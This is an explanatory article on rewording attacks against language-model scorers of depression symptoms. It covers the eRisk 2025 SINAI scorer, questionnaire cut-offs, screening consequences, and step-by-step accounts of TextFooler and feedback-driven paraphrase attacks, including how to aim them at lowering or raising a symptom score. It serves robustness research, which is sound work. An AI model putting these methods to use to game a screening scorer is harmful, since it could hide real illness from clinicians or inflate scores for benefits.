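# Paraphrase and synonym attacks on language models that score mental-health symptoms

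## How language models score symptoms, and what a rewording attack is

A symptom scorer is a language model (a program like the one behind ChatGPT) prompted or trained to read a person's words and score the severity of symptoms of depression, anxiety or another condition. Researchers build symptom scorers mainly for screening, where a quick first estimate helps decide who should see a clinician. In a rewording attack, someone looks for a different way of saying the same thing that changes the score. The attacker may replace single words with words of similar meaning (synonym substitution) or rewrite a whole phrase or message (paraphrase).

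Language models score symptoms on the scales of much older questionnaires. On a questionnaire, a person picks one of a fixed set of answers for each symptom, so nobody has to interpret the person's own phrasing. A model has to infer the answer from free text alone, so the wording of that text can affect the score.

### The questionnaires behind the scores

The Beck Depression Inventory II (BDI-II), which Beck, Steer and Brown developed in 1996, covers 21 symptoms over the previous two weeks. Each symptom has four graded statements, which for sadness run from not feeling sad to being so sad or unhappy that one cannot stand it. Each symptom gets an item score, and the item scores add up to a total score. Severity bands are named ranges of the total, such as mild or severe. *Does categorizing scale scores with cutoff points affect hypothesis-testing results?* and *The relationship of psychological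 reactance, health locus of control* both use the BDI-II bands in the first row of the table below. The second row gives the bands that Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, set for a competition between symptom scorers.

Respondents to the Patient Health Questionnaire report whether each symptom occurs not at all, on several days, on more than half the days, or nearly every day. Its nine-item form, the PHQ-9, follows the nine criteria for major depression in the American diagnostic manual. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, compared its totals with interviews that mental health professionals held with 580 patients. Of the patients with major depression, 88% scored 10 or more, and 88% of those without it scored below 10. Ten has since become the usual cut-off, the total at which a screening result changes. However, the share of cases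 it detects depends on the type of interview used as the standard, and ranged from 67% to 88% in a later pooled analysis of about 44,500 people cited in *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*. The PHQ-8 drops the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, and keeps the cut-off of 10.

The Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS) gives two totals, one for anxiety and one for depression. Snaith's *The Hospital Anxiety And Depression Scale* presents it as a simple tool for physicians who treat physical illness and feel unsure about judging mood. Some items measure the absence of a good feeling. On Ohio State University's form, a patient who never feels cheerful scores 3 on the item about cheerfulness. Strokengine's *Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS)* gives the score bands from the original 1983 publication.

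| Instrument | Items, each 0–3 | Total | Severity bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDI-II, usual bands | 21 | 0–63 | minimal 0–13, mild 14–19, moderate 20–28, severe 29–63 |
| BDI-II, eRisk 2025 bands | 21 | 0–63 | minimal 0–9, mild 10–18, moderate 19–29, severe 30–63 |
| PHQ-9 | 9 | 0–27 | minimal 0–4, mild 5–9, moderate 10–14, moderately severe 15–19, severe 20–27 |
| PHQ-8 | 8 | 0–24 | as PHQ-9, with severe 20–24 |
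| HADS, each subscale | 7 | 0–21 | normal 0–7, borderline 8–10, probable case 11–21 |

### One scorer, step by step

eRisk is a yearly competition on detecting health risks from online text, part of the European evaluation forum CLEF. In 2025 its organisers added a pilot task in which each team's system held a conversation with simulated people and then estimated how depressed they were. Parapar and colleagues made twelve of these personas with ChatGPT. A system had to return a BDI-II total, a severity band and up to four key symptoms for each one. Five teams took part, with 13 runs between them. CLEF's *eRisk* page for 2026 lists the task again, this time with personas that anyone can obtain from Hugging Face, a public repository of models.

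Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe in *TalkDep* how they built the personas. Three clinical psychologists designed a template with a life history, a style of speech, a preset BDI-II total and up to four prominent symptoms. The personas are instructed not to diagnose themselves, so a system has to infer depression from indirect talk. Two psychologists outside the design team then talked with every persona and rated the set 3.92 out of 5 on average for realism and related qualities. The preset totals run from 5 to 40. Two personas, with totals of 12 and 13, count as mild under the eRisk bands but minimal under the usual ones.

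The SINAI group at the University of Jaén in Spain took first place. In *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025*, Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues (2025) report that they first gave the whole job to a single model, which struggled to hold a coherent conversation while tracking symptoms systematically. They then split the job between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, so that one talks with the persona while the other only reads the chat and scores it.

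The conversing model always opens with a question about mood and sadness. The persona answers, and the system adds the answer to a log. The scoring model receives the entire log and returns its reasoning, a set of symptom scores, and the name of one symptom for which more information is needed. The conversing model asks about that symptom next. This repeats until the scoring model returns "None" instead of a symptom name. The conversation then ends, and the latest scores become final. For the first round, the team removed everything in the prompt that could produce a "None", so that there would be at least two exchanges.

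The team tested three ways of asking questions. In one run, the conversing model showed empathy and added a short invented personal experience. In another it showed empathy alone, and in the third it only asked questions. The scoring prompt was the same in all three.

That prompt restricts the scoring to the persona's own messages. It starts all 21 symptoms at 0 and uses the same four anchors for each: 0 is "not at all", 1 is "mildly, it doesn't bother me much", 2 is "moderately, it was very unpleasant but I could stand it", and 3 is "severely, I could hardly stand it". The BDI-II instead words its answers separately for each symptom. Its top answer for self-dislike is that one dislikes oneself. A persona who says exactly that hasn't indicated how hard the feeling is to bear, so the model has to guess the score under the SINAI anchors.

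A second rule, which matters more for rewording, requires the scoring model to give a symptom a 0 when it cannot reliably score it from the messages. A zero can therefore mean that the symptom is absent, that it never came up, or that it came up in words the model did not connect with it. The total score does not distinguish these cases. They are probably common because the SINAI conversations averaged only 6.54 messages for 21 symptoms. The team was counting on single answers to reveal several symptoms.

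### How well it did

The organisers used three measures. The category hit rate is the share of personas whose estimated total lands in the right severity band. SINAI's best run reached 0.66, or eight personas out of twelve. The key-symptom hit rate is the share of a persona's main symptoms that the system named, and there the best figure was 0.29. The overall-level score rescales the error in the total to a number between 0 and 1:

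(63 − |actual total − estimated total|) / 63

SINAI's best average on it was 0.93. Since 63 × 0.07 = 4.41, the estimates were off by about 4.4 BDI-II points on average.

No single run achieved all three figures. The run that scored 0.66 on category hits scored 0.92 and 0.21 on the other two measures. The run that scored 0.93 and 0.29 on those measures put seven of the twelve personas in the right band (0.58), just one fewer than the run with 0.66. Marmol-Romero and colleagues attribute the 0.66 to the run with empathy alone, but Parapar and colleagues list the same results with run numbers 0 and 1 exchanged, so it is not certain which style earned which result. The questions-only run came last of the three, at 0.41, 0.88 and 0.21.

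An overall-level score of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that ignored the conversation and gave every persona an 18 would score 0.83 on the totals that Wang and colleagues list. That would beat five of the 13 runs and tie with two more, yet put only three of the twelve personas in the right band. Naming four of the 21 symptoms at random would find 19% of the key ones on average, so SINAI's key-symptom score of 0.29 is only a little better than chance, and 0.21 is barely better. The system estimated the overall severity of a persona's depression fairly well but was poor at identifying which symptoms stood out. This is a problem when studying rewording, because a change in phrasing affects particular symptoms first and the total only through them.

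Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues (2025), in *DS@GT at eRisk 2025*, came second with one prompt that made a single model both interviewer and scorer, an approach SINAI had abandoned. They ran it on several larger commercial models, with conversations of about 20 turns. Their best run scored 0.50, 0.89 and 0.27.

All of this concerns text that a language model wrote in the role of a patient. Wang and colleagues also gave pairs of persona transcripts to other models and asked which persona was more at risk. Llama 3.1 8B picked the one with the higher total in 47 of the 62 pairs on which it gave a verdict. So a small model can detect differences in severity between the personas, but ChatGPT produced their phrasing from a template, and it may vary less than the phrasing of real people.

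### Scorers that read recorded interviews

Most other symptom scorers read the transcript of a finished interview instead of holding a conversation. Merzougui, Dias and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*, used DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 research interviews in which people talked to an on-screen interviewer and also filled in the PHQ-8. In their basic prompt, they ask the model for all eight item scores at once. They also include a rule much like SINAI's, telling the model to score a symptom zero if the conversation does not clearly mention or imply it.

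Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, use more steps to get from the text to the score. Their model answers 23 questions about a transcript, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Some concern symptoms, some the tone and focus of the person's language, and some habits of thought such as catastrophizing. A linear regression then turns the answers into a PHQ-8 total. In a design like this, wording can affect the score in more than one way, since some of the questions are directly about style.

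In *LLAMADRS*, Kebe, Girard and colleagues used 541 interviews with psychiatric inpatients and the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which clinicians fill in by scoring ten items from 0 to 6. For every model they compared, asking for each item's score separately and adding up the answers gave a smaller error than asking for the total directly.

Llama 3.1 8B, the model SINAI used, was also tested in two of these studies, where it did worse than on the personas. Its average error was 17% of the scale with Merzougui and colleagues' basic prompt and 14% with Kebe and colleagues' item-by-item method, compared with 7% at eRisk. The scales and prompts differ too much for a strict comparison, but the higher errors are a reason not to read the eRisk figures as accuracy on patients.

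### Defining a rewording attack

Let x be the messages a person wrote, x′ a reworded version, and S a scorer whose instructions stay fixed. The score shift is

S(x′) − S(x), on condition that x′ means the same as x.

S can be one item score or the total. Both are worth checking, because a rewording that raises one item by a point and lowers another by a point leaves the total unchanged. A shift that moves the total across a cut-off or into another severity band is called a band flip. For example, a one-point drop in a BDI-II total from 14 to 13 is a band flip from mild to minimal.

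The errors reported above measure how far a score is from a reference total, while the score shift measures how far the score moves when the wording changes. Accuracy figures alone do not show how much a scorer's results depend on wording. A scorer that is five points too low for everybody could still give the same score for every phrasing, and one that is right on average could change by several points with each new phrasing.

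A rewording counts as an attack only if it keeps the original meaning. Suppose a person writes "I'm exhausted nearly every day." Changing "exhausted" to "worn out" is a synonym substitution, and "hardly a day goes by when I have any energy" is a paraphrase. A fair scorer should give all three versions the same score. If the new version is "I get tired sometimes", the score should fall, and the change is not an attack. "I'm exhausted a lot" is a harder case. It would pass for the same thing in ordinary talk, but it loses the frequency that separates a 3 from a 2 on the PHQ-9. The SINAI anchors are based on how bearable a symptom is, so that change matters less there, and softening "exhausted" to "tired" matters more. Whether two sentences mean the same thing therefore depends partly on what the instrument measures.

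An attack can try to lower or raise the score. A lowering attack looks for the x′ with the smallest S(x′), as someone might who wants to hide symptoms from a screening system. A raising attack looks for the x′ with the largest S(x′), for instance to qualify for a service. In theory, the zero rule should make lowering easier. To lower an item score, a rewording only has to describe the symptom in terms the model fails to recognise, because the rule then assigns a 0. To raise an item score, it has to make the model rate the symptom as worse without claiming anything worse. Experiments are needed to test whether lowering is easier in practice, because the eRisk results cannot establish this.

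Natural rewording happens without any intent to change the score. Two people may describe the same symptoms differently, one person may describe the same complaint differently on different days, or a translation or writing tool may change the text before it is scored. The same formula gives the shift for attacks and natural rewording, but the relevant figure for an attack is the largest shift among all the rewordings the attacker can try, while for natural rewording it is the shift a person is likely to meet. Evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. A scorer with small typical shifts may still have a weak spot that a patient search would find, and a success after thousands of attempts is little evidence of how often ordinary speakers use the same phrasing.

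The effect of rewording is hard to measure in systems like SINAI's for two reasons. First, many models choose their output partly at random, so scoring the same text twice can give different results. The spread of those results is the noise floor, and a smaller shift is not evidence of sensitivity to wording. Marmol-Romero and colleagues left the model's sampling settings at their defaults and published no repeated scores of the same chat, so their system's noise floor is unknown. Second, the scoring model also steers the conversation. If a reworded answer in the second turn changes which symptom the next question covers, the rest of the conversation changes too, and the final scores reflect both the rewording and the different interview. Measuring the effect of the rewording alone requires keeping the rest of the log fixed and rescoring it.

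### Rewording the messages or rewording the instructions

The definition above covers only changes to the person's words. Developers can also reword the instructions they give the model, and studies of "prompt sensitivity" often do this. Lee and colleagues had a model rewrite their scoring prompt and ran the assessment again. On the main test set of 46 interviews, the average error rose from 2.91 to 3.22 PHQ-8 points. That is a small change, because ten runs with the original prompt and some randomness in the model's answers gave average errors between 2.85 and 3.45.

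Their test shows that one rewritten prompt left one scorer's average accuracy about the same. It does not show how far individual people's scores moved, since shifts up and down can leave the average error nearly unchanged. It also does not show what happens when the participants' answers change, which is what a rewording attack exploits. The developer writes the instructions once and can test them before anyone uses the system, but the people being screened write their answers in wording the developer has never seen.

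In the SINAI paper, the caption under the scoring prompt with the four anchors and the zero rule includes the words "synonym generation attack stage". The prompt has no step that generates synonyms, and Marmol-Romero and colleagues do not explain the caption, describe such an attack, or report results for one. Their study usefully describes how a symptom scorer works, but it provides no evidence on whether synonyms change the scores.

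## Why a small change in wording can change a screening result

A small change in wording can change a screening result because of how symptom scores are calculated. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens. The studies of scorers and questionnaires used below did not test synonyms or paraphrases, so they can show how much a score shift would matter but not how common such shifts are.

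### Whole-number scores

A scorer usually has to give each item a whole number from 0 to 3, even when the text falls between two of them. The underlying model assigns a probability to each score. Suppose that for tiredness it gives 0.50 to a score of 1, 0.48 to a score of 2, and 0.01 each to 0 and 3. If changing one word swaps the two large probabilities, the most likely score goes from 1 to 2. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, compared this method with a finer one that averages the four scores, weighted by their probabilities. With averaging, the same word change would move the item's score only from 1.49 to 1.51.

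When item scores are rounded to whole numbers, a small shift leaves most items unchanged and moves a few by a full point, so the average shift is no larger than it would be without rounding. If a rewording makes every symptom seem 0.1 points milder, roughly nine items in ten keep their score and one loses a point. Over the 21 items of the BDI-II, the total falls by about two points, as long as few of the items are already at 0.

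A two-point change in a BDI-II total can be enough to change a screening result. Under the usual bands, moderate starts at 20, so a person with a total of 21 would move from moderate to mild if two items each fell by one point. Under the eRisk bands, moderate starts at 19, so the same person would stay moderate. A person whose total fell from 25 to 23 would stay moderate under both.

### Shifts in the same direction

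The total falls by two only because both items moved the same way. If four items each move by one point in random directions, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four fall and a 6 in 16 chance that the total stays the same. If something pushes all four down by one point, the total always falls by four.

Rewriting a desperate message in a calm voice changes the impression the whole message gives, and the model may then lower its scores even for symptoms whose description barely changed. Lin tested 880 combinations of model, instructions, answer format and scoring method on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Within a typical combination, the item scores agreed closely (a median of 0.91 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1). But across the combinations, this consistency had almost no relation to how well the scores separated people above the PHQ-8 cut-off from people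 below it. Lin's explanation is that a model can spread one overall impression across all the symptoms, whether or not the impression is right. Real symptoms of depression also tend to occur together, so high consistency alone doesn't prove that a model is doing this.

### When unclear means zero

The SINAI system scores an unclear symptom as 0, so rewording a single sentence can lower the total by two or three points. "I wake at three every night and lie there until morning" should earn a high score for sleep. A human listener would take much the same meaning from "I've got to know the small hours very well lately," but if the scorer doesn't recognize this as a sleep problem, it has to give sleep a 0.

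One of the five instructions Lin tested was to rate only symptoms the participant explicitly reported and to treat undiscussed ones as absent. Compared with the other four, it cut the median share of people flagged for follow-up by 27 percentage points, although the interviews were identical. A large part of many scores therefore came from inference. The lower scores were not necessarily worse, because many combinations had flagged far too many people. For the typical combination, the share flagged ranged from 14% to 99% depending on the model, while 30% of participants had reached the cut-off on their own questionnaires.

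People often describe their symptoms only partially in interviews. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked transcripts of interviews with 343 people for evidence of symptoms. Across 2,744 pairs of a person and a symptom, they found no evidence in 42.6%, partial evidence in 40.2% and sufficient evidence in 17.1%. Even where the clinical scale or questionnaire recorded the symptom as present, 76% of the transcripts lacked sufficient evidence of it. Wording can matter most in the partial cases, because a slightly clearer or vaguer phrase may determine whether the model counts the symptom.

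The exact shares are uncertain because language models judged the evidence by strict criteria, and another model had first reformatted the English transcripts. The type of interview also seems to make a big difference. Chinese psychiatric interviews contained sufficient evidence for 74.1% of the pairs, compared with only 1.9% for English research interviews from the same family as DAIC-WOZ.

A scorer doesn't have to assume that a symptom is absent because the transcript doesn't mention it. *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters* (2026) prompts the model to return "null", meaning no value, when a transcript has no information about an item, so a clinician can see which symptoms never came up. The developer still has to decide how to compute a total with items missing. If the software counts each null as 0, unmentioned symptoms are again scored as absent.

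### From one person to a screening programme

In a hypothetical clinic that screens 1,000 people, 100 are depressed and the scorer detects 85 of them. If rewording pushes a fifth of those 85 below the cut-off, the scorer detects 17 fewer people, or 68, and the number of missed cases rises from 15 to 32.

The starting figures are close to those of a real depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 100 studies in which participants completed the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview. About 10% of them had major depression. In the studies whose interviews came closest to a clinician's own procedure, the usual cut-off score of 10 detected 85% of the participants with major depression and correctly cleared 85% of the others.

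Negeri and colleagues also report accuracy at other cut-offs, which can be used to calculate the effect of a shift in scores. Lowering everyone's total by three points has the same effect as raising the cut-off from 10 to 13. For the clinic's 1,000 people, their figures give the following numbers.

| Change in everyone's total | Depressed people missed, of 100 | Other people flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
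| 3 points lower | 33 | 63 |
| 2 points lower | 25 | 90 |
| 1 point lower | 19 | 108 |
| no change | 15 | 135 |
| 1 point higher | 11 | 180 |
| 2 points higher | 8 | 234 |
| 3 points higher | 5 | 288 |

A fall of about three points on a 27-point scale therefore corresponds to losing a fifth of the detected cases, because many depressed people score close to the cut-off. In the same pooled data, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) found an average total of 13 among depressed participants and 4 among the rest (*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*).

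Rewording that raises scores instead causes false positives. If everyone's total rises by two points, the clinic finds seven more depressed people but also flags 99 more who are not depressed. Each of those 99 needs an assessment, which takes a clinician's time and may worry the person needlessly. False positives outnumber the newly found cases because most people screened are not depressed, so even a small rise puts many of them over the cutoff.

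The general population shows the same sensitivity to single points. Tomitaka, Kawasaki and colleagues (2018), in *Distributional patterns of item responses and total scores on the PHQ-9*, found that the totals of 5,372 American adults closely followed the curve

y = 0.20e^(−0.211x)

where x is the total and y is the share of people who have it. Each total is about 19% rarer than the one below it. If everyone scored one point lower, about 19% of the people at or above the cut-off would drop below it, and if everyone scored one point higher, the number above it would grow by about 23%. Language-model scorers can be just as sensitive. Lin found that in the steepest part of the range, each extra point by which a scorer overrated people on average flagged another 13 people per 100. That figure compares different scorers reading the same words, but a rewording that moved everyone's score by a point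 should have a similar effect.

Rewording probably changes some people's scores more than others'. The clinic could correct a uniform shift by moving the cut-off by the same amount, but this can't correct an uneven shift, because it changes how many people the scorer flags and not the order in which it ranks them. If rewording pushed 17 depressed people below the cut-off and 17 other people above it, the clinic would still flag 220 people, so the change wouldn't show in the number of referrals. Lin met the same limit when correcting for differences between scorers. Resetting two scorers' cut-offs with questionnaire results from 40 participants halved their disagreement, but they still disagreed on one participant in five.

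### Who might reword, and why

Some people have reason to fear the consequences of admitting symptoms. Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2021), in *Mental health screening amongst police officers*, had 90 Australian officers answer the same questions twice, first for their employer and then confidentially for researchers. The officers declared to their employer only 76.3% of the symptoms they reported in confidence. The third with the most severe symptoms declared the smallest share, 70.3%, compared with 84.1% in the mildest third. For depression alone, the difference was not statistically significant.

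*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) found a similar pattern among 611 British military personnel in Iraq. Of those who answered anonymously, 4.8% had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1.7% of those who gave their names. The difference for common mental disorders, a group that includes depression, was again not significant. In the anonymous group, 46.6% agreed that they would be seen as weak if they sought help. Some people have more than a career at stake, and *Perceptions, Reporting, and Responses to Depression Among Black Sub-Saharan African Immigrant Adults* describes undocumented women who kept their distress secret because any contact with an institution, even a health visit, risked deportation.

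These studies concern people who leave symptoms out rather than reword them, but they do establish a motive for understating symptoms. Free text lets people do this without leaving anything out. The young people interviewed for *Stigma and its impact on disclosure and mental health secrecy* favoured selective disclosure, which for them included knowing how much to disclose. A person who wants to be honest without causing alarm may well mention every symptom in the mildest words that are still true.

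Other people gain from a higher score. According to *The Detection of Malingering*, people in Italy with one form of depression could receive monthly disability payments of 270 to 500 euros, which gives some people a reason to fake or exaggerate symptoms. A patient can be ill and also fake symptoms, according to *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology*. Someone who is ill and afraid of being turned away may choose the strongest words that are still accurate.

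Wording can also change without anyone trying to change the score. A person may ask a writing assistant to tidy up a message before sending it, for example. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three language models rewrite personal narratives and measured 13 features of style. All three shifted every feature in the same direction, whether the prompt said "improve" or only "rewrite". The rewritten stories were more abstract and more distant from the events. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), edits by language models increased positive language by 37% to 54%. Those texts were essays about self-driving cars, so messages about low mood may change differently.

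*Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) includes rewrites of messages closer to what a symptom scorer would read. In one message, a person sits in a corner feeling hated, alone, unworthy and violated. Apple's standard rewrite drops "unworthy" and adds that it felt "as if I had done something wrong and was being punished". Worthlessness, guilt and feelings of punishment are separate items on the BDI-II, so the rewrite removed evidence for the first and added evidence for the other two. The "concise" setting kept "hated, unworthy, and violated". The standard rewrite changes the meaning, so it isn't a paraphrase, but a person in a hurry might send it anyway.

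Translators face a similar choice when a language has no exact match for "several days" or "worn out". Speech recognition can also change a person's words before they reach the scorer. When Lin replaced human transcripts of the interviews with automatic ones, 5% of the screening decisions changed in the median comparison and 37% in the worst. Automatic transcripts contain mistakes as well as variant wordings, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rewording, but what the speakers said was the same in both versions.

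Finally, some people's ordinary way of speaking is uncommon in the text a model learned from. A person who describes depression as a weight on the chest or as thinking too much may be using their community's standard expression, which a rule like SINAI's may score as 0. How much people say may also matter. Lin found that participants who talked more were flagged more often than their questionnaire totals predicted, although the cause is unclear.

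### Is this any worse than ticking the wrong box?

One could argue that a scorer that can be fooled by rewording adds little to the risks that screening already carries, because anyone can already falsify a questionnaire. A police officer who wants to hide insomnia can tick "not at all". People also fake symptoms they don't have, and this is so familiar that researchers have built tests of how well they do it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, participants had to fake major depression on a symptom questionnaire to gain sick leave. The same people could lie to a chatbot in plain words.

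The objection is largely right about people who deliberately conceal symptoms. Lying is easier than searching for a rewording that lowers the score, and it works on every screening instrument. The comparison with lying is weaker for people who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

A person can change a questionnaire total only by changing an answer, but a symptom scorer can give a different total when the person describes the same symptoms in different words. The difference isn't absolute, because answers like "several days" and "more than half the days" also leave some room for choice. A clinician who reads a reworded message can still find the symptom in it, whereas a false answer on a questionnaire removes the symptom from the record. People who want a higher score could also get one by rewording, without making a false statement that anyone could hold against them.

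People who fill in a questionnaire also know which boxes they ticked. Someone whose writing assistant softened a message cannot tell that the score fell, and the clinic sees only the total. Questionnaires also have errors that go unnoticed, because people misread items. But as Lin points out, anyone can see and dispute a questionnaire's questions and cut-off, while the choices built into a scorer are usually hidden in software.

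The reply's claim that rewording affects some groups more than others is less certain. If it does, the harm could be considerable. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who are depressed, and the way the second group describes symptoms lowers its PHQ-9 totals by three points. By the figures in the table, the clinic would miss 15 depressed people in the first group and 33 in the second. Lowering the cut-off to 7 for everyone would reduce the number missed in the second group to 15, but it would also raise the number wrongly flagged in the first group from 135 to 288.

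Questionnaires are also less accurate for some groups than for others. Among the officers that Marshall and colleagues surveyed, constables declared 64.9% of their symptoms to their employer, while inspectors declared 81.6%. One study in the review of African immigrants found that 25% of Somali refugee patients diagnosed with depression denied being depressed, compared with none of the other patients. Negeri and colleagues found that the PHQ-9 wrongly flags somewhat fewer men than women and somewhat fewer people over 60 than younger people. A symptom scorer would be less fair than a questionnaire only if its gaps between groups were larger, and testing that requires giving both to the same people.

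## How synonym and paraphrase attacks are built, and when they keep the meaning

Most rewording attacks follow procedures that researchers developed for text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. Adapting these procedures to a symptom scorer takes only a few changes. Checking that the new wording keeps the meaning is much harder, because symptom scales measure degrees of feeling and near-synonyms often differ in degree. A classifier that only separates good moods from bad ones can treat "sad" and "miserable" alike, but the two words may deserve different scores on a scale from 0 to 3, so a change in score after the swap may be correct.

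### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a synonym attack that many later studies use or build on. The attacker can submit any text to the classifier and see the predicted label and its probability, but knows nothing about the model's inner workings. The program starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly and works as follows.

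1. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. The words with the largest falls go to the top of a list. Very common words such as "the" and "when" stay off the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
2. For the word at the top, it collects up to 50 candidate synonyms. It finds them in a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers.
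3. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and drops those that make the new sentence too dissimilar from the old one, according to a program that compares whole sentences.
4. If any surviving candidate changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and moves on to the next word on the list.

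This kind of search is called greedy, because it takes the best swap available at each word and doesn't go back to reconsider.

Jin and colleagues tried TextFooler on BERT, a Google language model that was among the best of its time, using 1,000 texts from each of five collections of reviews and news articles. The attack changed 6% to 22% of the words and cut BERT's accuracy from 86–98% to 7–19%. A typical long film review of 215 words needed about 13 word changes and 1,100 queries to the model.

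The ranking step was essential. When the program picked words at random but still chose the most damaging synonym for each, accuracy on short film reviews fell only to 68%, compared with 11.5% for the full method. Making real news look fake was also much easier than making fake news look real. An attack on a symptom scorer could be just as lopsided, so a result for lowering scores wouldn't necessarily hold for raising them.

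### Newer ways to search

TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words in a text. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, use fewer queries by first deleting sentences or other long stretches, then testing single words only inside the stretch that matters most. Against a small version of BERT, this reduced the average number of queries per attack on long film reviews from 425 to 362, with almost no loss of success. Depending on the search method, their attacks on Llama 3 changed its classification of 97% to 100% of the long reviews it had classified correctly, but of only 66% to 69% of short news items. Belde and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have people check the replacements.

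A clinic's scorer is unlikely to answer hundreds of queries from one person. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using other models to rank words and test synonyms. It deliberately changes too many words, then restores the originals where the swaps contributed least. It sends only the ten most promising versions to the real target, and the attack succeeds if any of them works. On Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5, it changed the label of 32% to 42% of news items and 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews. Those models are several generations old, and stronger ones may resist better, but some symptom scorers, including SINAI's, run on small models of this kind.

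Other attacks need less information from the target model. *LBA* (2026) uses a small number of queries and only the final label, which is like knowing someone's severity band but not their score.

### Paraphrasing with a language model

An attacker can now ask a language model to rewrite a whole passage instead of swapping words. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), language models reword text to mislead other language models that classify it from an instruction alone. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), models paraphrase a statement repeatedly and receive the classifier's result for each attempt as feedback.

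The attack closest to one on a symptom scorer is designed to raise the ratings that language models give when they review conference papers (Kaneko, 2026, *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*). An attacking model writes eight paraphrases of a paper's abstract. The program puts each one into the paper, and the reviewing model rates the whole paper. The attacking model then receives the paraphrases with their ratings and writes eight new ones intended to score higher. This repeats for 32 rounds. Each paraphrase's rating is the average of eight runs, which reveals smaller differences than a single run would. One attack therefore takes 32 × 8 × 8 = 2,048 ratings, plus a few initial ones.

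Two automatic filters remove bad paraphrases. One compares the words of the original and paraphrased abstracts and requires a similarity of at least 0.85. The other rejects a paraphrase if a language model assigns it a much lower probability than the original.

For papers in the AAAI conference format, which are rated from 1 to 8, the average rating rose from 3.0 to between 4.4 and 5.7, depending on the attacking model. The same number of paraphrases written without feedback raised it only to 3.5, so most of the gain came from the search. The successful paraphrases also raised ratings from reviewing models that were not used in the search, but by less. Across five conferences, the original papers averaged 2.7. The paraphrased versions averaged 4.2 to 4.5 when the reviewing model used in the search gave the final rating, and 3.2 to 3.8 when a different model did.

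Three doctoral students compared 64 of the paraphrased abstracts with the originals, giving 2 for exactly the same meaning, 1 for a partial difference and 0 for a completely different meaning. Their averages were 1.7 to 1.8, about the same as for the paraphrases written without feedback. An earlier attack with no filter for meaning averaged 0.5 to 0.7. This is better evidence that the meaning survived than there is for most synonym attacks, but an average of 1.7 could mean that as many as three abstracts in ten partly changed in meaning. The students were also comparing scientific claims, which are easier to check than subtle differences in feeling.

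### Aiming the search at a symptom score

Kaneko's method needs almost no changes for a symptom scorer. The person's message takes the place of the abstract, and the rest of the conversation stays fixed. The attack then searches for the largest or smallest averaged score shift,

s̄(x′) − s̄(x),

where s̄ is the average score over several runs on the same text.

TextFooler needs more changes. It has to rank words by how far the average score moves when it deletes each one. Because it can't stop at a change of label, it continues until no remaining swap helps or it reaches a limit on changed words. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, adapted TextFooler and similar attacks to paper reviews in much this way. They looked for the largest rise in the sum of a paper's scores for originality, clarity and other qualities, and counted a rise of at least one point as a success.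 To decide where to start in a long paper, they had the model write a review and looked for passages that the review repeated. An attack on SINAI's scorer could use the reasoning returned with its scores in the same way.

Whole-number item scores make it harder to rank the words, because deleting a word often leaves the score unchanged and many words tie. Averaging the scores from several runs breaks some ties. If the attacker can see the probability of each possible score, an average weighted by those probabilities reveals even smaller effects.

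Random variation can also make a useless attack look successful. Suppose a scorer's total varies with a standard deviation of two points across repeated runs on the same text. Averaging eight runs reduces this to about 0.7 points. Kaneko's settings produce 256 paraphrases over the 32 rounds, and even if the paraphrases make no difference, the highest of the 256 averages will be about two points too high by luck. To avoid this, a researcher has to score the highest-scoring paraphrase again in fresh runs and report only the new scores. A one-point threshold for success also means little unless the noise floor is well below one point.

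Someone with a copy of the scorer can run it two thousand times, unlike a person in a waiting room. SINAI's scorer would be easy to copy because the model is open and the team published the prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose a scorer that uses the SINAI anchors gives the message "I feel drained most afternoons, and the housework takes me twice as long" an average of 2.0 for loss of energy. (All scores in this example are invented.) Deleting "drained" lowers the average to 1.0 and deleting "twice" lowers it to 1.8, so an attack meant to lower the score starts with "drained". The table shows four candidates.

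| Replacement for "drained" | Result of the filters | Average score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| drainage | removed, because it is a noun | – | – |
| emptied | kept | 1.5 | wrong sense of "drained" |
| tired | kept | 1.3 | milder |
| sapped | kept | 1.9 | about the same |

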